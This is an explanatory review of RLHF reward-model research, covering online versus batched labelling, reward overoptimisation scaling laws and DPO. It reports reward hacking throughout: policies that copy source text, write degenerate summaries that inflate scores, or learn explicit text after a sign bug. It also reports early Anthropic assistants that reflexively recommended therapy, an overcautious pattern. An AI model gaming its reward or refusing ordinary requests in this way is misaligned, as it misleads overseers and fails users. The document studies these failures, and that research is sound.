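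*HAF-RM* (2024) also trained both heads on preference data, and found that the network tended to give higher scores to answers from its own language-model head. That bias would be a problem if the same network served as both policy and reward model.

### One network that writes and judges

Since 2025, some developers have returned to full sharing, but without a reward head. Instead, the policy itself reads an answer and writes a verdict on it. In *SPARK*, Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025) argue that a separate reward model lags behind the changing policy. Their model answered maths questions that had an answer key, and a program turned the marked answers into exercises in judging whether an answer was correct, choosing the better of two, and repairing a wrong one. Every batch of answers supplies new exercises without human labelling, which avoids the shortage that stopped Ziegler's team.

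The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 49.1 to 58.8, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the answer key reached 55.2. Ordinary training also improved the model's judging, from 42.0 to 50.0 on average, though most of that gain came from one visual maths benchmark. This is consistent with the hope that practising a task helps a model judge it. However, the answer key supplied the policy's reward, so the policy could not earn reward from errors in its own verdicts.

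The same approach did badly on code. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a single adapter on a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs, compare them and repair the ones that failed. After five rounds, the model's KL divergence from the original was about 34 times that of a model trained only on test results, despite a stronger KL penalty. The average length of the programs it trained on fell from 185 tokens to 95, and it solved 77.1 per cent of unseen problems, down from 79.6 before training. That drop is about four problems out of 164 in a single run, so it is weaker evidence than the shift in the outputs. Repair exercises also had twenty times the weight of comparisons, so training the model to judge may not have caused the poor results. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest separate adapters for writing and judging.

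*EvoRubrics* (2026) similarly uses two adapters on one base network. One writes answers and the other writes the grading criteria, which a third model applies. *Cooper* (2025) instead keeps the policy and the reward model as separate networks and updates both during training.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest, using the policy network itself as the judge in a large production model. For tasks whose answers a program cannot check, the network judges answers against written criteria, replacing reward models that output a number. Reinforcement learning trains its writing and judging together, with a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek reports that the scoring is highly robust. But because the judge and the policy share all their weights, every update to the policy can change the judge, even when no person has checked its verdicts on the new outputs.

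For a reward head trained on human comparisons, the 2019 decision to use separate networks for the policy and the reward model still looks right, and keeping the language-model head seems to be an improvement with little overhead. Using one network for both is more promising when the model writes its judgments as text and a program can generate plenty of judging exercises. It is not yet known whether this also works when human preference is the only standard.

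### Online against offline labels

Ziegler and colleagues also trained policies with offline labels, which made no clear difference on the style tasks. With 5,000 labels each, the offline and online policies split the comparisons 50–50 for happy continuations and 48–52 for descriptive ones. The offline policy with 5,000 labels did almost as well as one with 20,000, and labellers preferred its continuations to those of the original GPT-2 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for descriptiveness.

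"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggests that the style tasks need very little data, citing earlier evidence that language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a few examples. The outputs were also only 24 tokens long, and the KL target kept the policy fairly near the original model, so the first labels may have covered most of what the policy later generated.

For summaries, however, with 60,000 labels each, the online policy beat the offline one on 64 per cent of Reddit posts and 65 per cent of news articles, according to the paper's table of human evaluations, though its introduction gives 71 per cent for Reddit posts. The researchers also noticed that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

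Each percentage in the table comes from 1,024 articles or posts, with three labellers voting on each, so the sampling error is about 1.5 points. Training is a larger source of uncertainty, because two runs with identical settings can produce quite different policies, and the team could not afford to repeat runs that needed human labels. On ROUGE, the word-overlap score, the online policy led by about three points on news and by almost nothing on Reddit posts. The team warns that the lead on news may be largely noise.

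Other results in the paper support that warning. On Reddit posts, the online policy with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40 per cent of the time, ten points below an even split. More labels should not make a policy worse, so the gap probably reflects chance differences between runs. The online policy's win rate against the offline one was 14 points above an even split, which is not a much larger gap. Online labelling probably helped, since both human evaluations favoured it, but the evidence is weaker than in Pong, where Christiano and colleagues averaged several runs and the offline policy sometimes failed outright.

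### Summaries that copied the text

Labellers preferred the online summaries to the human-written ones on 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. The researchers found this suspicious and checked how much of the text was new. The policy had copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on news articles.

A program that copied the first three sentences of every text beat the trained policy 55–45 on Reddit posts and 60–40 on news, and it beat the human-written summaries 97 and 89 per cent of the time, respectively. The policy was somewhat more selective. It began a summary with the post's first three words 28 per cent of the time in general, but only 0.2 per cent when the post opened with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "so". "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" does not attribute this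 selectivity to the reward model, because the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

Copying has one real advantage, which is that a copied sentence usually remains true. The authors checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy:

| Policy | Accurate on Reddit posts | Accurate on news |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate human summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
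| Imitation, then human preferences | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human preferences only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Labellers had instructions to penalise invented information but none about copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied before any reward training. The copied summaries were more often accurate, and training made them more common. On this account, the labels rewarded accuracy as intended, and copying was the easiest way for the policy to produce accurate summaries.

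Labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, which accuracy alone does not explain. The authors suspect that some labellers used a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful, so a labeller can work faster by rewarding copying. A reward model trained on those choices learns to reward copying too.

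Frequent retraining could not correct this, because the reward model was predicting the labellers' choices correctly. Retraining may even have made the problem harder to see, because as copying spread, more questions offered four copied summaries and labellers had fewer chances to choose a good paraphrase. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a general risk of training the two models together, which is that errors build up and feedback can no longer correct them easily once the policy stops producing varied outputs. The win rates did not help reveal the problem either, since labellers from the same company, with the same instructions, produced both the training labels and the final evaluation.

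The team gave 5 per cent of the questions to five labellers each, and two of the authors later answered 100 of these questions for each of two tasks. The table shows how often two people picked the same one of the four outputs.

| Who answered | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a labeller | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
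| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

The paper's main text gives 38 and 46 per cent as the agreement between authors and labellers, but its appendix gives those figures as the agreement between pairs of labellers. If the appendix is right, labellers agreed with one another more than with the authors on summaries, but not on happy continuations. A shortcut that labellers shared and the authors didn't would produce this pattern, though the margins of error are too wide to establish it.

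Higher agreement among labellers would therefore not have been enough to show that the summaries were improving. If every labeller had checked only for copying, agreement would have risen and the reward model would have predicted their choices better, but the summaries would have been no closer to what the researchers wanted. The researchers' own labels were an independent check, but they covered only outputs from the original GPT-2, before reinforcement learning had made copying the norm.

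### The case for labelling in batches

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the disappointing summaries on poor labels, and thought online labelling had made the labels worse. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, had to return answers quickly enough to keep the training run going. It mixed in test questions on which trusted labellers had already agreed, and removed people who did badly on them. But by the time it identified a careless labeller, some of that person's answers could already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers often discovered a fall in label quality only after a run had ended.

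Distribution shift also affected these checks. The test questions used outputs from the original GPT-2, so they resembled the real questions less and less as the policy changed. A labeller could eventually have told the two apart. Even a labeller who answered every question honestly would have been tested on outputs unlike those the current policy produced.

The engineering was difficult too, because a fault in any part of the system could stop or spoil the rest. The team often had to switch to offline training to find and fix a fault, then switch back. In one run, a bug reversed the signs of the reward and the KL penalty. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so while the team slept, the policy learned to write only fluent text of that kind.

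These problems led Ziegler's team to recommend batched labelling, which Anthropic and Meta later used for their chat assistants. The reward model stays frozen during each round of policy training, so labellers have days instead of minutes to do their work, and researchers can test the reward model before any policy trains against it. Researchers can still retrain it from scratch on all the labels after every batch, as the team did online. The team also cited simulations of a dialogue system in which batched and online training performed about equally well.

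Developers then have to decide how large each batch of labels should be. *Open Problems* explains that collecting new labels too often wastes information in the existing ones, while waiting too long lets the policy move to outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. Without labels on those outputs, developers may not notice this.

Batches also leave time between rounds to read the outputs and discuss them with labellers. Ziegler and colleagues also suggest making the questions less ambiguous, for instance by asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Labellers who disagree about which of two faults is worse may still agree that both are present. Fixing the copying would also have required changing the instructions, since a labeller with unlimited time and no rule against copied sentences could reasonably have kept choosing them.

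## Training against a fixed reward model: summaries in 2020 and simulated labellers since 2022

Because Stiennon and colleagues labelled in batches, they could test how far they could optimize a policy against a fixed reward model before its scores stopped being useful. They trained several policies against the same reward model, let some move much further from the starting policy than others, and asked people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved with light training, but got worse with heavier training even as the scores kept rising.

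Later experiments replaced the labellers with a large reward model. This made it cheap enough to measure the full rise and fall in the policy's quality as it trained against a fixed reward model, and to estimate the expected benefit of retraining that fixed model.

### Summaries of Reddit posts, 2020

Poor labels had spoiled the 2019 summaries, so the team first set out to improve the labels. Labellers did paid training on questions the researchers had already answered, and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Before seeing a post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. In a test on one model's summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent.

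Copying was also no longer the best strategy. In the summaries of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, 46 per cent of the word pairs also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49 per cent for a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for those of an imitation-only model ten times its size.

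For the overtraining experiment, the team used an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about 47,000 comparisons. The summaries in those comparisons came from people, from models trained to imitate people, and from policies at most about 3 nats away from such a model. The team trained new policies against this reward model with different weights on the KL penalty. A lower weight let a policy move further away and get a higher average score, and one policy reached a distance of 250 nats.

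Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Because the human-written summaries had an average score of zero, the Bradley–Terry formula roughly predicts a policy's win rate from its score. A score of 1 gives a predicted win rate of 73 per cent, and a score of 3 gives 95 per cent. As scores increased, the actual win rate rose at first, then lagged further and further behind the prediction. Eventually, policies with higher scores won less often.

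The summaries from the 250-nat policy show what earned a high score by then. A post about a broken fridge became "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The summaries of posts about a roommate's rent, a girlfriend's ex and a colleague who watched Netflix all day used nearly the same words. In each one, somebody is stubborn, a compromise has failed, the situation is "negatively effecting" something, and the writer begs for help. The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

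The begging may come from an error that the team found in a separate test. About two thirds of the team's posts were about relationships, and people who write such posts often want advice. For the test, the team took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose writers don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher about two times in three. A 6.7-billion-parameter one did so about a quarter of the time. Such an error does little harm on ordinary summaries, but a policy with enough freedom can put a plea for help into every summary it writes.

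The reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it longer, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 89 per cent of the time, and other people preferred it equally often. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the rates were 66 per cent for the reward model and 76 per cent for people.

Stiennon and colleagues showed that fixed formulas have the same weakness. They used best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes which outputs people see without training the model, and its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 nats for n = 64. When the program picked summaries by ROUGE, the word-overlap score, quality peaked at a smaller n and at a much lower level than when it used a learned reward model.

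After the overtraining experiment, the team collected roughly 17,600 more comparisons, about 12,000 of which included a summary from a policy trained against the earlier reward model. Those policies were about 4, 9 and 19 nats from the imitation-only model. The team trained its final reward models on all the labels. It stopped training the final policies at 18 nats for the smaller one and 14 nats for the larger, so both stayed within the range the new labels covered. The team did not repeat the overtraining experiment with a final reward model, so the results don't show how far the new labels moved the peak.

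### A reward model in place of the labellers

Each point on such a curve requires a policy and enough human comparisons to estimate that policy's win rate. Training the larger summarisation policy took about 320 GPU-days, and collecting the labels took thousands of hours. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simulated the labellers instead of using people.

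"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the winner. The researchers set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the original policy's answers average 0 and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above that average.

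One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as the number of samples grew.

| Samples (n) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
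| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only go up as the sample grows, because the program has more answers to choose from. The gold score jumps around on a single question, but its average over many questions rises and then falls smoothly. A weakness of the method is that the gold model's scores are a stand-in for human judgement and have errors of their own, as in the riddle, where it scored the pothole above the right answer, the sponge.

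### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the original policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, so a policy at 25 nats has d = 5. For best-of-n, the average gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The researchers fitted the constants α and β to the results. In both formulas, α sets how steeply the gold score climbs and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.

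For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where the slope of the curve, α − β log d − β, equals zero. This is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the score is β times d. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, with a gold score of 1.36. At d = 5 the score has dropped to 0.98. At d = 7.39, about 55 nats, it is back to its starting value of 0, and beyond that the policy is worse than the one it started from.

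The researchers chose these formulas by trying several on their data, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because they chose it using results for n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats) and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). A known flaw in the reinforcement learning formula is that its slope becomes infinite as d approaches 0, which can't be right for a policy that has barely changed.

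PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to reach its peak gold score and to fall from it, so a developer can't take a safe KL limit from one method and apply it to the other. The difference arises because best-of-n chooses among answers the original policy already writes, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO changes the policy at every step, some of those changes have no effect on the reward, and without a penalty its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that people judged PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally good when their average scores matched.

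### Size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models delayed the fall in gold score. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy, while β shrank steadily as the proxy grew. A slightly smaller β lets the policy train for much longer before the gold score falls. If β in the invented example drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from 7.4 to about 20 nats and the best gold score rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

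More comparisons helped too, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. To check whether these proxies had trained for too few steps, the researchers went over the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once. This lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, against 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, with the same number of training steps, lowered it to 0.655 and produced much better gold scores, so the new comparisons made the difference. Gao and colleagues were less sure that the threshold applies beyond this setup, because they had expected larger reward models to need fewer comparisons to pass it, and some of their unpublished results suggested as much.

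Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. This is surprising because a larger policy might be expected to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. But the experiment compared only two policy sizes, so it could easily have missed a trend.

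The result for the KL penalty challenges standard practice most. Policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score at the same distance from the original policy. The penalty only made them settle closer to the original policy, which a developer could also achieve by ending the run early. At a given distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and PPO already limits how much the policy changes at each update. If the result holds more widely, the penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak in gold score but can't raise that peak, and the developer still needs other evidence of where it is.

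### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways this can happen into four kinds, and Gao and colleagues used two of them to explain their curves.

In the regressional kind, the measure equals the true value plus random noise. Choosing the answer with the highest score then partly means choosing the answer with the luckiest noise. If the gold scores and the noise both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score s is

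s × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)].

If the gold scores have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected gold score of 1.6, and one with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 3.2. The proxy exaggerates the improvement by more as the score rises, but the expected gold score never goes down. Noise of this kind can therefore explain why the gold score climbs more slowly than the proxy score, an effect captured by the α term, but it can't explain why the gold score eventually falls.

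Gao and colleagues explain the fall with the extremal kind of error, in which a pattern holds over the normal range of outputs and fails outside it. In the cooking example, longer answers were better only up to a point. As the policy moves further from the original, more of its answers lie outside the range where the pattern holds. The researchers attribute most of the β term to such errors, and take the lower β of larger reward models as a sign that these models cope better with unfamiliar answers. This is an interpretation of the curves, since the experiment didn't measure the two kinds of error separately.

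The adversarial kind, in which a policy actively manipulates the reward model, did not appear. The researchers thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves could break down for more capable models.

The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so neither curve includes the harm that mistaken labels do, as in 2019, when labellers rewarded copying that the researchers didn't want. The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, so they may have shared errors that a person wouldn't make.

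### What k rounds of retraining should add

If the fall comes from answers unlike those already labelled, labelling the new answers should reduce it. Gao and colleagues calculated the size of the reduction from their reinforcement learning curve.

Suppose a developer labels in batches, dividing a run of total distance d into k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. Each round then covers a distance of d/k with a reward model suited to its starting point, so the curve begins again from zero and the round adds

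(d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)].

Adding up k rounds cancels the division by k in front, and log(d/k) equals log d − log k, so the total is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

This is the original curve plus βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 5, the formula gives these results:

| Rounds (k) | Distance per round | Final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 4.44 |
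| 8 | 0.625 | 6.18 |

Part of the advantage comes from choosing d = 5, where a policy trained against one reward model is already well past its peak. But even a developer who stopped at that peak would get only 1.36 from a single reward model, less than a third of what four rounds give. The extra term contains β but not α, so on this account retraining reduces the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the effect of ordinary noise.

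One of the formula's two assumptions is that α and β stay the same in every round, which means that each new reward model must be as accurate on its policy's outputs as the original was on the first policy's. If each reward model trained only on new comparisons, maintaining that accuracy for four rounds would take four times as many labels as one round. A developer with a fixed number of labels would have fewer for each round, and a reward model trained on fewer comparisons is less accurate.

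The comparisons may also get harder. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with one another 69 to 71 per cent of the time on pairs of summaries from imitation-only models, but about 60 per cent of the time on pairs from the final policy. The margin of error on the 60 per cent figure is about six points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Their larger reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, from 70 or 71 per cent to 62. Two good summaries from the same policy are plausibly harder to tell apart, and noisier labels would make later reward models worse than the first.

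The other assumption is that distances add up, so four rounds of 1.25 take the policy to 5. Gao and colleagues based this on the steady growth of d during training runs that each used a single reward model. The assumption might not hold when the reward model changes. If new labels teach the reward model to penalise a bad behaviour, the policy may use part of the next round to undo what it learned in the last one.

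The researchers tested neither assumption and listed repeated rounds as future work. They also noted that the formula must fail once the rounds become short enough, because it relies on the part of the curve near d = 0, which they knew to be wrong. Taken literally, it gives a gold score of about 12.5 after 100 rounds, or more than twelve standard deviations above the original policy's average answer. The formula is a good reason to run a few rounds of retraining, but a developer can't use it to decide how many.

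### More labels from the same policy

A developer could instead spend the same money on more comparisons of the original policy's answers. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much this can help. Gao's team had found that more data was better but had not found a clean formula for the effect.

In their mathematical model, the gold scores of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. People compare M pairs of answers, chosen without any knowledge of the scores, and the policy may move at most K nats from the reference model on average. A fraction p of all the answers is relevant to any given prompt. However the developer trains the reward model, the average gain in gold score is then at most

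σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Up to a constant factor, this is the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a set of comparisons and a reward model that achieve a gain of this order, so a better proof could lower the limit by at most a constant factor.

Both parts of the limit arise because the best of N random draws improves very slowly as N grows. For a normal distribution, it is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A budget of K nats allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of exp(K) answers, so it can bring a gain of at most σ√(2K). The labels also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, carry no information about any others. The best guess for an unlabelled answer is therefore the average score, so at best the policy can pick the top answer among the roughly 2pM labelled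 ones that suit the prompt.

Once labels are the limiting factor, adding more helps little. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √log M from 3.03 to 3.39, or 12 per cent. Doubling √log M from 3.03 would take 10¹⁶ comparisons. The law also suggests that K, the distance the policy moves, should grow in step with log M. Ten times as many labels add 2.3 to log M, so they justify only about 2.3 more nats. A policy that moves further is optimising against distinctions that the labels don't support.

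To test the law, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. One fixed model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, adding prompts to make the larger training sets, and used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached for any number of answers.

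For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in those peaks, and one based on log M explained 99.0 per cent. A curve based on √M explained 80 per cent, and a straight line in M explained 57 per cent. The slow growth is therefore well supported, but the exact formula is less certain. Log M fitted slightly better than √log M when the researchers made the labels noisy, although the two larger proxies favoured √log M with noise-free labels. The fit also held from 600 comparisons upward, which is a reason to doubt that the 2,000-comparison threshold in the 2022 experiments applies generally.

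This limits the simplest way to improve a reward model, which is to collect more labels of the same kind. Suppose a developer with 90,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers collects 270,000 more. By the square-root law, √log M rises by about 6 per cent. If the developer instead used the same number of labels for four rounds of 90,000, each on the current policy's answers, the gold score would rise from 0.98 to 4.44 under Gao's formula with the invented values. The size of the difference means little, because the second figure depends on those values and on untested assumptions. The reason for the difference is more general, because more labels on the original policy's answers make the reward model better at judging those answers, while the later policy writes different ones.

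The proof of the square-root law requires the pairs to be chosen in advance, without information about the scores. Labelling a second batch of answers that the first reward model scored highly would break that condition, so the limit as proved would no longer apply. Nobody has derived the limit that would replace it, so the law does not establish that labelling in rounds does better. Aouad and colleagues left adaptive collection and tests on human preferences to future work. They also did not train any policies. Their method only selected or reweighted answers that the fixed model had already written, so it never had to score the kind of text that the 250-nat summarisation policy produced.

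### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula that Ziegler and colleagues gave for the best possible policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so c(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the probabilities of the policy and the reference model:

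loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))], where Δ = β log [π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)],

for a comparison in which the labeller chose A over B. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of A by 5 nats and lowered that of B by 7. Then Δ is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so the policy implies a 77 per cent chance that a person prefers A. The developer adjusts the policy to reduce this loss over a fixed set of comparisons. The policy doesn't have to write any answers during training, and no reward model has to score them.

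Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation occurs even without a separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation comparisons, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rate rose and then fell. Runs that allowed a large KL divergence did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

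Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao's team found for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the results don't favour either formula. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest was more robust and showed little or no decline with one of the related methods. Correcting for length, a known weakness of DPO, changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

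The cause differs somewhat from that in ordinary RLHF. A DPO loss constrains only the answers in the comparisons, which are a tiny share of everything the model could write. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model finds the first two equally likely, and two labellers disagree about which of those two is better. The loss is lowest when the policy also makes the first two equally likely. Giving each 50 per cent meets that condition, but so does giving each 1 per cent and the unjudged third answer 98 per cent. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues saw the probability of both labelled sequences fall during training, with much of it going to sequences that were not in the data.

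Developers can't rely on the usual accuracy test to catch the problem, because among models of the same size, the share of pairs that the policy's implied rewards ranked correctly had no clear relation to the quality of its summaries. New comparisons of the current policy's answers would constrain probabilities that the original data did not constrain, and Rafailov and colleagues cite several studies in which adding such data during training improved the results.

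## Anthropic's and Meta's chat assistants, 2022 and 2023: new comparisons as the model changes

Gao and colleagues calculated what repeated rounds of labelling should add, but did not run any. Anthropic had described such rounds with human labellers earlier in 2022, and Meta followed in 2023 with nearly nine times as many comparisons. Roughly once a week, both companies had labellers compare responses from the newest version of their chat assistant, then retrained the reward model on the results.

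### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant with 52 billion parameters. A labeller typed a request, saw two replies, picked the more helpful one and continued the conversation from there, so one conversation typically produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, labellers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of each pair.

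The replies came from three kinds of model. Anthropic had trained the starting model to respond as if its prompt included examples of helpful conversations.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies (usually 16), chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning, over about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

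In each weekly round, the team trained the best policy it could, collected comparisons of that policy's replies, and added them to all the earlier ones. It then trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. Bai and colleagues call this "iterated online" training. In Ziegler's terms it was batched labelling, because each reward model stayed fixed while a policy trained against it.

The team had noticed that its reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a shortage of labelled replies of that quality. A policy trained to earn high scores writes such replies, so labelling them supplies the missing data. Best-of-16 sampling also produces better replies, but by the formula in the previous section, its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 1.8 nats.

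The final reward model was less accurate when comparing better replies. It picked the preferred reply in 74 per cent of test pairs from the starting model, 70 per cent of those from best-of-n sampling and 67 per cent of those from the policies trained with reinforcement learning. These figures are evidence against the assumption in Gao's formula that accuracy is the same in every round.

Reinforcement learning also narrows the range of replies a policy writes, and comparing two nearly identical replies provides little information. Anthropic therefore showed labellers replies from several policies at once, from different rounds and different points in training. This also let the team measure whether the newer policies were better.

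### New comparisons against old ones

Labellers clearly preferred the final assistant to one trained only on the older comparisons. But the final assistant also had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled experiment with two policies trained under identical settings. The first policy's reward model was trained on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the starting model, and the second's on the same total, made up of about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Labellers clearly preferred the second policy.

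More data cannot explain that result, but other differences might. Only a third of the mixture came from policies trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the weekly rounds contributed beyond best-of-n sampling. Each policy was also trained on prompts from its own set of comparisons, so the prompts differed as well as the labels. Bai and colleagues say their labellers probably improved over the project, which would make the later comparisons better for reasons unrelated to the policy. As in the 2019 summarisation work, there was only one run of each kind. I still expect that most of the benefit came from the newer replies, since that fits the Atari results, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

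### Checking one reward model with another

Asking people to compare policies at every stage of training is slow and expensive. Anthropic also tried a check that needs no new labels. It divided the older comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. It then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the policy's replies.

One reward model supplied the reward during training, and a second, which had no influence on the policy, scored the same replies as a check. The two agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave the replies a higher average score than the second did, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first model. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones, across sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

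However, both halves of the data came from the same labellers and models, so both reward models could learn the same error, such as the crude length rule in the cooking example. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such shared errors make the test inconclusive. A gap is good evidence that a reward model needs new labels, but finding no gap is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

To check the scores, the team also had people compare snapshots of the policy from different points in its training. The reward model overestimated how often the later snapshots would win. A significant part of this error came from a difference between the training and test conversations. During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the test people talked to the competing policies from start to finish. The overestimate shrank when the team scored the test conversations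 instead of the training ones. A change in the prompts can therefore make a reward model less accurate in use, even if the policy stays the same.

The KL penalty did little to restrain these policies. Its coefficient was 0.001, and the KL divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

### Replies that recommended therapy

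New comparisons help only if they cover the behaviour that needs correcting. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. These policies scored at the upper end of the labelled data's range for harmlessness, but still well within its range for helpfulness.

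Bai and colleagues traced the problem to the labelling task. Because labellers picked the more harmful reply and continued from it, the data contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request. The reward model learned what replies should avoid, and a flat refusal is enough to avoid it. The weekly rounds added no harmlessness comparisons, as the table shows. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, and the team recommended that labellers pick the best reply in future.

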